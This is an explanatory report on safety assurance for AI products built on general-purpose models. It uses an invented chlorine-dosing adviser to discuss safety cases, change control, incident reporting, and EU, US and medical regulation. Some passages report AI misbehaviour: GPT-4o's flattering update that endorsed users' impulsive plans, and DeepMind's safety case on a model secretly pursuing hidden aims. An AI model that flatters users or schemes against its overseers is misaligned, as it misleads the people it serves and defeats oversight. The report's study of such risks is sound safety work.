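If the utility's sensors drift by 10% between calibrations, the integrator's test results no longer apply to this plant, even though the integrator has kept its promises. The utility could calibrate more often, or the integrator could repeat its tests with less accurate readings.

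### From hazards at the plant to requirements on the model

The work starts at the plant, because the developer and integrator can't know which errors are dangerous until someone has listed the hazards there. Too much chlorine can harm people who drink the water, and too little can leave germs alive. For each hazard, engineers from the utility and the integrator work out which errors by the AI adviser could cause it. For example, the adviser might mix up units, or recommend yesterday's dose again after heavy rain has changed the river water.

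*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for the next step, in which engineers assign some of the whole system's safety requirements to the machine-learning component. How strict these requirements are depends on the rest of the design, including any conventional device that provides a second line of protection. The engineers can also take into account staff who check the output, but they have to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to accept whatever a computer suggests.

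The engineers may have to repeat this analysis later, even at the same site. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria. Those criteria vary with demand and capacity, so a hospital may need a new analysis when its unit fills up.

The engineers then turn each requirement into something they can measure. In one of the guidance's examples, a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians correctly from 50 metres before a crossing, so the box its model draws around each pedestrian must be at most 10% larger than necessary. For the adviser, the engineers might turn "do not overdose the town" into a limit on how far a recommended dose may differ from the one a water chemist would choose, and a maximum share of recommendations that may exceed that limit.

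Some requirements have to pass from the deployer back to the integrator and the developer. A company that trains a model for a single job can respond to them by collecting more data and retraining it. A frontier developer is unlikely to retrain a model for one town's waterworks, but the integrator can still ask whether the developer has tested the model on tables of sensor readings and how long it will keep a version available. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the integrator can choose another model, add a safeguard, or limit the product to an easier task, such as flagging unusual readings instead of recommending doses.

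### What developers send down the chain

McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers pass on a list of their models' typical faults, which would help with the hazard analysis. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, would like customers to get more than a list. They consider RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people, which wants a frontier AI agent to write some of its product code. They conclude that such a company would benefit from a "component safety case", a safety case for the model that the company could use in building its own safety case. Frontier developers do not currently supply these.

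The closest thing available to them was Google DeepMind's published case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. To do that, a model would need both some awareness of its own situation and the ability to conceal its aims as well as the most skilled humans could. Google's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

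*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by an overlapping team, praises the case's clarity but finds gaps. The case does not specify whether "the AI model" means the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. It also does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A chlorine overdose that put thirty people in hospital would fall far below this. Google was writing about use inside the company, so it had no reason to consider a waterworks, but a case written for customers would have to fill these gaps.

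For now, integrators mostly have system cards, usage policies and version names to work with. They should assume that most of a model's behaviour is not guaranteed and test that behaviour in their own product.

### Modular safety cases, AMLAS and the BIG argument

The parties can combine their guarantees, assumptions and evidence in a safety case. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A modular safety case has linked parts that different organisations can write and revise.

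McDermid and colleagues sketch one with four kinds of module. For the chlorine adviser, the developer would write the module on the general-purpose model, covering dangerous capabilities and guardrails with evidence from evaluations and red-teaming. The integrator would write a module on the model's specific purpose, which is to recommend doses. This module also covers document retrieval, so the integrator would have to justify the dosing manual that the product searches.

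The system module covers the whole waterworks, including backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight. The ethics module weighs the benefits against the risks and records who has accepted those risks. The townspeople bear the risk of a bad dose while the utility may save money, so a regulator might have to accept the trade-off on their behalf.

This structure comes from *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects the technical and social arguments, and a grounded one builds on established safety practice. The main claim in the sketch is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, inside and outside the conditions its designers defined. The utility would therefore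 have to explain what happens in a flood that the adviser was never meant to handle.

AMLAS, from the University of York, provides the module for a model with a specific purpose. It has six stages: define the scope, set the model's safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At the end of each stage, the engineers write part of the safety argument and attach the evidence from that stage. The argument rests on an explicit assumption that someone has correctly worked out what the system needs from the model. The safety case for the overall system has to justify this assumption, because the model's safety case does not.

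AMLAS suits a model trained for one job better than it suits a frontier model. It is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and its data and training stages are designed for engineers who control both. An integrator that rents a model has to rely more on the other stages. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* extends AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, but the integrator would still need access to the training.

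*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing on development and offering little software support. The criticism is mostly fair. AMLAS has a full stage on deployment, but it refers readers elsewhere for the argument that a system remains safe in use.

Splitting a safety case into parts can obscure how those parts interact. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal for a separate safety case for one phase of a model's training, because the stages of development affect one another and a safety case is valuable because it covers the whole. The same problem can occur between organisations. If the integrator and the utility each assume that the other is watching for faulty sensors, both modules may look sound even though nobody is watching. One party therefore has to be responsible for the complete case. The utility is the natural choice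 because it runs the plant, even if the integrator drafts most of the text.

### Trying the product in stages

Before anyone relies on the adviser, the utility can run a silent trial, which AMLAS calls a shadow deployment. The adviser receives live sensor readings, but its recommendations go into a log that operators can't see. Engineers compare each recommendation with the dose the operators chose and with the chlorine level later measured in the water. This gives an error rate for the adviser with that plant's sensors and river water.

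A silent trial can't show how operators respond to the adviser, so the next stage is limited use. The utility might let operators see the recommendations at one works, on day shifts only, and require them to enter every dose by hand. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a system that diagnoses eye disease. A hospital uses the system for six months to advise clinicians, who make the diagnosis themselves. Limited use can also expose display faults like those in the Kenyan clinics, where alerts did not reliably appear on screen.

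Once the product is in wider use, AMLAS requires the deployer to monitor the main assumptions and have a response ready if one fails. In the guidance's example, a car has a pedestrian detector that works only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The chlorine adviser could likewise stop making recommendations when the river is muddier than it ever was during the trial.

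AMLAS also requires a log of erroneous behaviour. Before deployment, engineers use their test results to log the errors they expect and plan how the system should respond to each. Errors that appear in use go into the same log.

### An invented example: 24 chlorine doses a day

In this invented example, an assistant at a water plant recommends a chlorine dose every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and 1% of its recommendations are dangerously wrong. The integrator's range limit rejects doses that are too high or too low but misses 5% of the dangerous ones. Staff check the remaining doses and miss 20% of the dangerous ones. An independent shut-off stops the pump if the chlorine level becomes dangerous, but fails 1 time in 100.

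| Step | Dangerous doses left per year | Who supplies the figure, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 24 recommendations a day, 1% dangerously wrong | 87.6 | The utility supplies the number of doses. The integrator estimates the error rate on data from similar plants, and the utility confirms it in a silent trial |
| Range limit misses 5% | 4.38 | The utility sets the safe range, and the integrator runs known wrong doses through the limit |
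| Staff miss 20% | 0.876 | The utility plants wrong doses in simulator exercises |
| Shut-off fails 1 time in 100 | 0.00876 | The shut-off's maker provides test records, and the utility tests the installed device |

The result is about one hazardous dose in 114 years. If staff always trust the assistant, their check prevents nothing and the rate rises to one in 23 years. The most effective safeguard in this example is the shut-off, which contains no AI. Without it, there would be a hazardous dose about every 14 months, even with staff checking.

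These figures are uncertain. A 30-day silent trial produces 720 recommendations, of which about 7 would be dangerously wrong. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2%, and that alone widens the estimate of 114 years to between 57 and nearly 300. To support the claim about the shut-off by testing, the utility would need about 300 tests without a failure. At one test a week, that would take almost six years, so the utility would have to rely mostly on the maker's records.

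A single town may also accept a risk of one hazardous dose in 114 years, but the integrator may not. If 1,000 similar towns used the product, they would have nearly nine hazardous doses a year between them.

The developer supplies none of the numbers in the table, but its model updates can change the error rate overnight. If an update triples the rate to 3%, the town can expect a hazardous dose every 38 years instead of every 114, or about every 8 years if staff always trust the assistant. Nothing at the waterworks has changed, so the staff have no obvious reason to check more carefully.

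### Why the multiplication can mislead

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each failure rate applies to the cases that the earlier safeguards missed. In symbols, with a vertical bar meaning "given that":

P(hazardous dose) = P(wrong) × P(limit misses | wrong) × P(staff miss | wrong, limit missed) × P(shut-off fails | wrong, limit missed, staff missed)

Multiplying failure rates that were measured separately assumes that the failures are independent. The 20% miss rate for staff probably breaks this assumption. If the utility measured it with all kinds of wrong doses, some were absurd and any operator would have noticed them. In practice, the range limit removes those before staff see them, leaving mostly plausible errors. If staff miss 80% of these, the estimate changes from one hazardous dose in 114 years to one in 29 years. The utility should therefore test staff only with doses that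 pass the range limit.

A shared sensor can do more damage. Suppose the operators' screen and the shut-off use the same chlorine sensor, and 1% of the dangerous recommendations occur because it has stuck at a low reading. Staff and the shut-off then miss all of these cases. Even if the range limit catches 95% of them, the overall rate becomes one hazardous dose in 19 years. A separate sensor for the shut-off would remove most of this risk, while a better language model would barely affect it.

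### Change control for hosted models

AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. With a hosted model, they can do this only if they know about the update, because a new version can reach the waterworks without anyone there installing it. Change control deals with this through version pinning, notice of updates, regression tests and a way to return to the previous version.

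Version pinning means that the integrator's software requests a particular dated version of the model instead of the latest one. This postpones a change of model, but developers eventually retire old versions, and a pinned version may lack recent security fixes. Pinning also keeps only the model constant. The integrator can still change the instructions or the stored documents, and the utility can replace a sensor, so these need version records too.

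A notice should cover what has changed, when the new version will arrive and how long the old one will remain available. Both versions have to be available long enough for the integrator and the utility to test the new one, so a week's notice is too short if the adviser needs a month-long silent trial.

In a regression test, the integrator runs earlier cases through the new version and compares the results. This is much faster than a new silent trial. In one week of live readings, the chlorine assistant would make about 2 dangerous errors at the old rate and 5 at the tripled rate, a difference that could easily be chance. If the utility has kept a full year of readings, the integrator can replay all 8,760 and would expect about 88 dangerous errors at the old rate and 263 at the new one. It should also compare the cases one by one, because a new version can fix some errors and introduce others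 without changing the total. A short silent trial is still worthwhile because the river or a sensor may have changed since the old readings were taken.

A deployer that needs to roll back may return to the previous version, if the developer still hosts it, or stop using AI. A water utility can return to manual dosing only if its operators still know how to do it, so they need regular practice.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows why it matters to be able to return to an earlier version. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and the full return to the earlier version took about a day. OpenAI said that the results of its standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's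 behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for this kind of flattery and went ahead. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

A school whose pupils used ChatGPT directly would have received the new version without warning, while an AI tutor pinned to an earlier version would have been unaffected. A regression test would have helped only if it covered flattery, for example by having a simulated pupil insist on a wrong answer.

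A safety case also needs an end date and conditions that cancel it early. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers justify how long a case stays valid and describe what behaviour would invalidate it. It notes that the Gemini case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve. For the adviser, a new model version or a doubling of rejected doses could trigger a review. The parties can also agree in advance which changes need only a regression test, much as the FDA can approve plans for future changes to medical devices.

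### Sending incidents back to the developer

If hazardous doses occur once in 114 years, nobody can learn much by waiting for them. The safeguards act far more often. In the example, the range limit rejects about 7 dangerous doses a month and would reject about 21 after the bad update. McDermid and colleagues, discussing Google DeepMind's safety targets, suggest treating each activation of a safeguard as an incident. A utility that counted these could notice the bad update within weeks. The count would not reveal an update that produced more wrong doses within the permitted range, so the utility should also record every dose that operators correct.

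A report helps most if it reaches whoever can fix the fault. The utility would send the integrator the sensor readings, the recommendation, the operator's response and the version numbers, and the integrator would rerun the case. If the product had retrieved an outdated manual or passed on the wrong units, the integrator could fix the problem itself. If the model had the right information and still recommended a dangerous dose, the integrator should forward the report to the developer.

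A developer that receives similar reports from several integrators can add the cases to its release evaluations and warn its other customers, who would otherwise discover the fault one by one. Before sending a report, hospitals and schools have to remove patients' and pupils' personal details, which takes staff time and may remove information that explains the error.

Reports and warnings also need to go somewhere more reliable than the public inbox OpenAI wrote to in the Medicare case. The developer, integrator and deployer should each have a named contact who can act on urgent messages day or night.

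### Whether safety cases become paperwork

A utility could complete all of these documents without making the water any safer, a problem safety engineers call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases would harm researchers' thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. People asked to show that a system is safe may well stop looking for its dangers.

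Feakins and colleagues accept much of this criticism as it applies to frontier AI. They find that developers mostly write safety cases after a model is finished, to justify releasing it. They reply that engineers in other industries start the case at the beginning of development, update it until the system is retired, and collect evidence about risks throughout. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful choices at every stage, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A safety case is probably more than paperwork if it led to changes, for example if the hazard analysis for the chlorine adviser led the utility to buy a second sensor.

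Outside review can also expose a weak case. Google had argued in its case that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment. This was a serious objection that Google had missed. But the review took six people one day a week for three months, which a small utility could not do for each product it buys. The integrator could pay for one review of the parts that all its customers share, and each utility would then need to check only its own sensors, staff and shut-off.

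Safety engineers disagree about another remedy, in which a red team writes a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe, and regulators read it alongside the safety case. McDermid and colleagues see merit in this. Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical, although Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers. They note that the British Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

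AI may make the paperwork problem worse, because a language model can produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the person who approves a system to write a statement of their own understanding. It would include evidence that they can explain the case, reason from it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise it. It would also list what they do not understand and whether that matters. The team has designed tests of these abilities but has not yet tried them on real decision-makers. At the waterworks, a tester might ask the manager what the operators and the shut-off would do if the chlorine sensor stuck at a low reading.

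## What laws, standards and contracts require each party to check and pass on

In the chlorine example, the developer gives notice of a new model version, the integrator passes on its test results and the utility reports bad doses. Few laws require any of this. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties that concern hospitals, utilities and schools until December 2027 or August 2028. The United States relies on voluntary guidance, a few state laws that bind only developers of the largest models, and whatever the parties write into their contracts.

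### Which products count as high-risk in the EU

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. The integrator is normally the provider of the ward assistant or the chlorine adviser. The developer is the provider of the general-purpose model inside the product and has separate duties.

The most demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, and Annex III of the Act lists these uses. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment. The new dates come from an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains which categories fall under each:

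| Area | What counts as high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Safety components in the supply of water | 2 December 2027 |
| Education | Systems that decide admissions, assess what pupils have learned or watch for cheating in exams | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | AI that is a device, or a safety component of one, where the device needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

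A hospital may have some products under each date, because Annex III also includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The homework tutor is probably not high-risk if it only gives hints, but it probably would be if it also assessed what pupils had learned and used the result to choose their next lesson.

The chlorine adviser is harder to classify. Under the Omnibus, a safety component is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The integrator decides the intended purpose and could describe the adviser as a way to save chemicals, but the adviser would still be a safety component if a wrong dose could hurt someone.

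The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of which AI systems are high-risk and which are not. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water are both high-risk. A tool that predicts when gas pipelines will need maintenance is not high-risk, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. A tool that warns electricity grid operators of a coming outage is also not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do.

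An integrator could compare its chlorine adviser to the grid tool, since an operator enters every dose and a separate device can shut off the pump. But according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. The electricity examples are inconclusive too, because they class anomaly-detection software as high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability but not when it detects anomalies for an operator to check. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

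Products already on sale when the high-risk rules take effect don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. For example, an integrator that sells its first chlorine adviser in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after December. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a council-run waterworks may get protection that a private one does not.

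The amended text does not specify whether a new version of the underlying language model counts as a significant change. If it does, integrators will have a reason to delay updates, including ones that would make the product safer. If it doesn't, an exempt product could eventually behave quite differently from the one first sold.

### What developers have to tell integrators

Model developers' duties have not been delayed. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer of a general-purpose model has to keep two sets of documents. The first, which only the authorities can ask for, describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results. The second is for integrators and has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do.

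The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the integrators' set, including the model's intended tasks, its licence, its number of parameters, the maximum size of an input and the origin of the data used to train and test it. It does not require test results, so the chlorine adviser's integrator would learn how much text the model can read at once, but not how often it misreads a table of sensor figures. It also does not set a notice period for withdrawing an old version.

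An integrator could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires seeing its test results. The developer could reply that the results are trade secrets, which the article protects. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to give integrators such documents, unless the model is in the Act's top tier, which covers models with "systemic risks".

A later duty may fill part of this gap. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or other component for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The agreement must cover enough for the provider to meet its own legal duties. The Omnibus made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

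The integrator could use such an agreement to obtain test results, early notice of updates and a promise to keep old versions running. But Article 25 is among the delayed provisions, and a firm with twenty employees is unlikely to get special terms from OpenAI or Google. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would help small firms, though nobody would have to use them.

Suppliers of general-purpose models need a written agreement even when the model is free and open-source, though suppliers of most other free, open-source components do not. An integrator can download an open-weight model without the developer knowing, so it's hard to see who would negotiate the agreement.

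### When an integrator or deployer takes on the provider's duties

Under Article 25, a hospital, school or other body becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name on the system
- makes a substantial modification to it
- changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A school that set up a general chatbot to grade final exams could have the same duties as a company selling exam software, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the rules.

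The chatbot's original provider would have to help. Under the Omnibus, this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a description of known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This list is much closer to what a safety engineer needs than the one in Annex XII.

However, the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. That is fair to a company that never meant its chatbot to grade exams. But a company can claim the exemption by adding one sentence to its terms of use, so many probably will. A school that used the chatbot for grading anyway would then have all of the provider's duties without the original provider's help.

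Integrators rarely become providers of the model itself. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* cites Commission guidance of July 2025, under which a company becomes a provider only if it modifies the model significantly. The guidance's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing instructions for a model or connecting it to a library of dosing manuals involves no training, so neither would meet this test.

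Who supervises a product also depends on whether the same company or corporate group makes both the product and the model. If it does, the AI Office generally supervises both. If a separate integrator makes the product, a national authority normally supervises it, while the Commission remains responsible for the model. After a wrong chlorine dose, the national authority and the Commission would then have to share information to find out whether the model or the dosing manual was at fault.

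### What hospitals, utilities and schools have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the integrator's instructions and assign oversight to people with enough training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative.

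Article 26 does not require deployers to test the product locally before using it. The closest requirement is the duty on input data, which a utility with badly calibrated sensors might breach. But a utility could install the chlorine adviser without a silent trial and still comply, provided the instructions didn't call for one. An integrator that wants its customers to run a trial should therefore write it into the instructions, which deployers are legally required to follow.

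Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs is useful after an accident, but it is a short record for testing updates. If a utility's system makes hourly recommendations and the utility deletes its logs after six months, it would have about 4,400 recommendations to compare with a new version's, instead of the 8,760 from a full year.

Some deployers also have to assess the effects on people's rights before they start using an AI system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education and health care as examples of such services. These deployers have to describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, but the assessment doesn't involve testing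 the product.

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment for the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A school with an AI admissions system would therefore have to do one. A waterworks with a high-risk AI system that advises on chlorine would not, and neither would a hospital whose system is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The Omnibus weakened a duty that applies to all AI systems, even low-risk ones. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law therefore no longer sets a standard of understanding for the waterworks operator who approves each dose.

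### Who has to hear about failures

After a serious incident, a deployer in the EU must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. OpenAI had no such legal duty in the Medicare case.

The EU requires deployers to report to integrators, but none of these articles requires the integrator to pass the report on to the model's developer. If three integrators each found that the same model confused milligrams with micrograms, all three could obey the law without telling the developer. The written agreements under Article 25 could provide for such reports if the integrator asks for this.

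The Act limits "serious incident" to events such as a death, serious harm to health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a dangerous dose that the range limit blocked would not qualify. The deployer might still have to report it as part of routine monitoring, but how often that happens will depend on the integrator's instructions.

American state laws on frontier AI concentrate on much larger harms. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered companies must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar requirement to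 report incidents, with a 72-hour deadline.

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm must also arise in certain ways, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An honest mistake in chlorine dosing would fall outside the definition even if it injured 60 people.

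Integrators can read the published reports, but the law doesn't entitle them to anything more. It also places no duties on hospitals, utilities and schools as deployers. State officials may therefore hear that a model has escaped its developer's control without hearing that a product built on it keeps giving wrong doses.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Under the framework, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, bias and ways they could fail, and support independent assessments of models that pose greater risks. Operators should monitor how AI systems perform in their plants and share the results with developers.

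That last recommendation is for users to report to developers, which EU law leaves to contracts. But the framework has no separate role for integrators, so it's unclear who should test the product that connects a model to a pump.

The department wrote the framework with an advisory board set up under President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and at about the same time the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including that board's. The framework had always been voluntary, so nobody's legal duties changed, and there is still no law requiring a utility or developer to follow it.

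The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, has started work on a possible successor, a "profile" that will apply its general framework for managing AI risks to critical infrastructure (Sheh and Stanley, *Concept Note*, 2026). ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors.

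The profile would help operators decide what they need from an AI system and communicate those requirements to developers and suppliers. Even if the profile stays voluntary, a small utility could copy the requirements into a tender instead of writing its own.

Some of those requirements will be hard for a language model to meet. Sheh and Stanley say critical infrastructure needs deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, but language models often reword or change their answers when asked the same question again. The integrator might have to meet this requirement with conventional software around the model, such as a program that enforces a fixed limit on doses. Sheh and Stanley also call for systems that get worse gradually when conditions are bad and that alert a supervisor.

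The profile was at a very early stage in April 2026. The project's web page, NIST's *Concept Note*, was last updated on 7 April. It offered the two-page note and a mailing list and mentioned a planned discussion channel, but had no draft of the profile.

### Developers' usage policies

Developers also set rules for their customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including critical infrastructure, education and medicine. An AI system that recommends chlorine doses would comply if an operator entered them by hand, but might not if it controlled the pump directly.

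Anthropic's September 2025 policy has similar requirements for health care and for academic testing and admissions. A qualified professional must review the model's output before it reaches the public, and users must be told that AI was involved. These requirements apply to consumer products, so a hospital AI assistant that only doctors use would probably be exempt. The policy's rules on infrastructure mostly forbid attacks.

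Google's 2025 terms for developers using its Gemini interface were stricter. They prohibited use in clinical practice, in anything that needs approval as a medical device, and in services aimed at people under 18. Those terms would have barred an integrator from building either the ward assistant or the homework tutor, though Google also sells its models to businesses under other contracts.

None of these policies describes a routine check that human review happens. A developer that hosts its model can look for misuse, but it cannot see whether a doctor read the answer before acting on it. Some hospitals also buy a service under which the developer doesn't keep their data, which protects patients but leaves the developer with even less to check.

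A usage policy gives the developer some legal protection whether or not customers follow it. If a hospital skips a review that the policy requires and an accident follows, the developer can cite the breach in a dispute over who pays. In the EU, a policy that clearly rules out high-risk uses might also free a chatbot's developer from having to help a customer who adopts the chatbot for such a use.

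### Liability and audits in contracts

Where the law sets no requirements, a deployer can write its own into the contract. The chlorine utility would want the contract to state which model version it is getting, how long that version will remain available and whom to call outside working hours. It would also want the right to inspect the integrator's test records. A European Commission network of public buyers has published voluntary model clauses for public bodies' AI contracts, including rights to information and audits.

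A right to audit is of little use to a utility that has nobody to do the audit. Large software suppliers usually offer a report by an outside auditor instead, but these reports mostly concern data security. A clean report would show that the supplier controls who can see customers' data, but not that the product recommends the right dose.

Software contracts also commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose a utility pays €50,000 a year for the adviser, and a bad dose costs it €5 million in compensation and repairs. With such a cap, it could recover at most 1% of its loss from the integrator. The integrator probably has a similar cap in its contract with the developer, so the developer, which controls the model, has the least to lose. A higher cap helps only if the supplier can pay, and AllHere, the company behind the Los Angeles chatbot, was soon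 unable to.

EU law limits how far these caps apply to injured people. New product liability rules cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a defective component caused the harm, its maker can be liable too, and no contract can exclude these claims. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, so a developer might have to show a court test results that it had no duty to show the integrator.

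People can use liability law only after they have been hurt, and only if they can trace the injury to the product. A patient who got a slightly wrong dose may never know. The law also does little for pupils who learned less maths because of an AI tutor, since the rules cover physical and medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under liability law.

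### The case against further duties

EU lawmakers themselves have supplied much of the case against adding more rules. The Omnibus describes complying with the AI Act as more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Without a standard, each integrator must guess what evidence a regulator will accept, and may pay for the wrong tests. The lawmakers also cited data showing that the old staff training duty was an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies.

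Duties can also overlap. Medical device makers, for example, already have to manage risks and report accidents under other laws. The Omnibus requires the Commission to decide by August 2027 where it can relax the AI Act's requirements because a sector's own rules protect people equally well. But the Omnibus also states that sector rules were not written for problems such as bias or unpredictable behaviour in a model.

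More paperwork might favour the largest companies, which can afford compliance departments. Small integrators could leave the market, and the remaining products would then be more likely to run on the same model. A developer might respond to a new duty by banning medical or infrastructure use in its terms, and some customers would continue that use without the developer's help.

These are good reasons to be wary of requiring a new assessment or certificate for every product, but weaker reasons not to pass on information that already exists. Developers of general-purpose models already have to write up their evaluation results for the EU authorities, so sending integrators a version would take little extra work. Developers would have to leave out some results, such as detailed accounts of how testers got past a model's safeguards, because these would help attackers. They could still include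 results on misread tables or confused units, which don't carry that risk.

Developers could also give advance notice of model updates with little effort, because they know about a change before their customers do. Acting on the notice would take customers more work. A town's waterworks, for example, would still have to find someone to rerun the tests before the old version was withdrawn.

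## How AI is checked in health care

Health care has more developed checks than utilities or schools because regulators were reviewing medical software long before language models existed. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some AI products before they go on sale and leaves others to the hospitals. England also regulates medical devices, and it requires both the company that supplies health software and the organisation that uses it to write a safety case, a rule that suits the chain from integrator to deployer.

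### When software is a medical device in the United States

US law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued in January, explains the four conditions for this exemption. The software must:

- not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
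- work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a published guideline
- give recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement
- let the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The ward assistant that recommends a gentamicin dose would probably meet the first two. It reads single blood results from the record, and the FDA counts such results as medical information. A continuous stream of glucose readings would count as a signal and make the product a device.

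The third condition is harder to meet, because the FDA thinks software that gives one specific answer is directing the doctor. But since January the agency has chosen not to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic.

Whether software meets the fourth condition depends on how much time the doctor has. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't check the basis for the software's recommendation and is more likely to accept it. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore avoid review, unlike software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The ward assistant would be a device if the integrator sold it for use in emergencies.

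Reviewing urgent uses more strictly makes sense, but doctors don't always check AI advice even when they have time. In the Kenyan audit, clinicians carried more than half of a model's harmful advice into their final notes.

The January guidance is looser than the version it replaced. According to National Law Review, it relaxes some positions the FDA had defended a year earlier when it rejected a petition. The FDA also made the changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes a product that is legally not a device from one that the FDA chooses not to regulate. An integrator has less security with the second kind of product, because the FDA could decide to regulate it without a new law.

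### How the FDA clears AI devices and their updates

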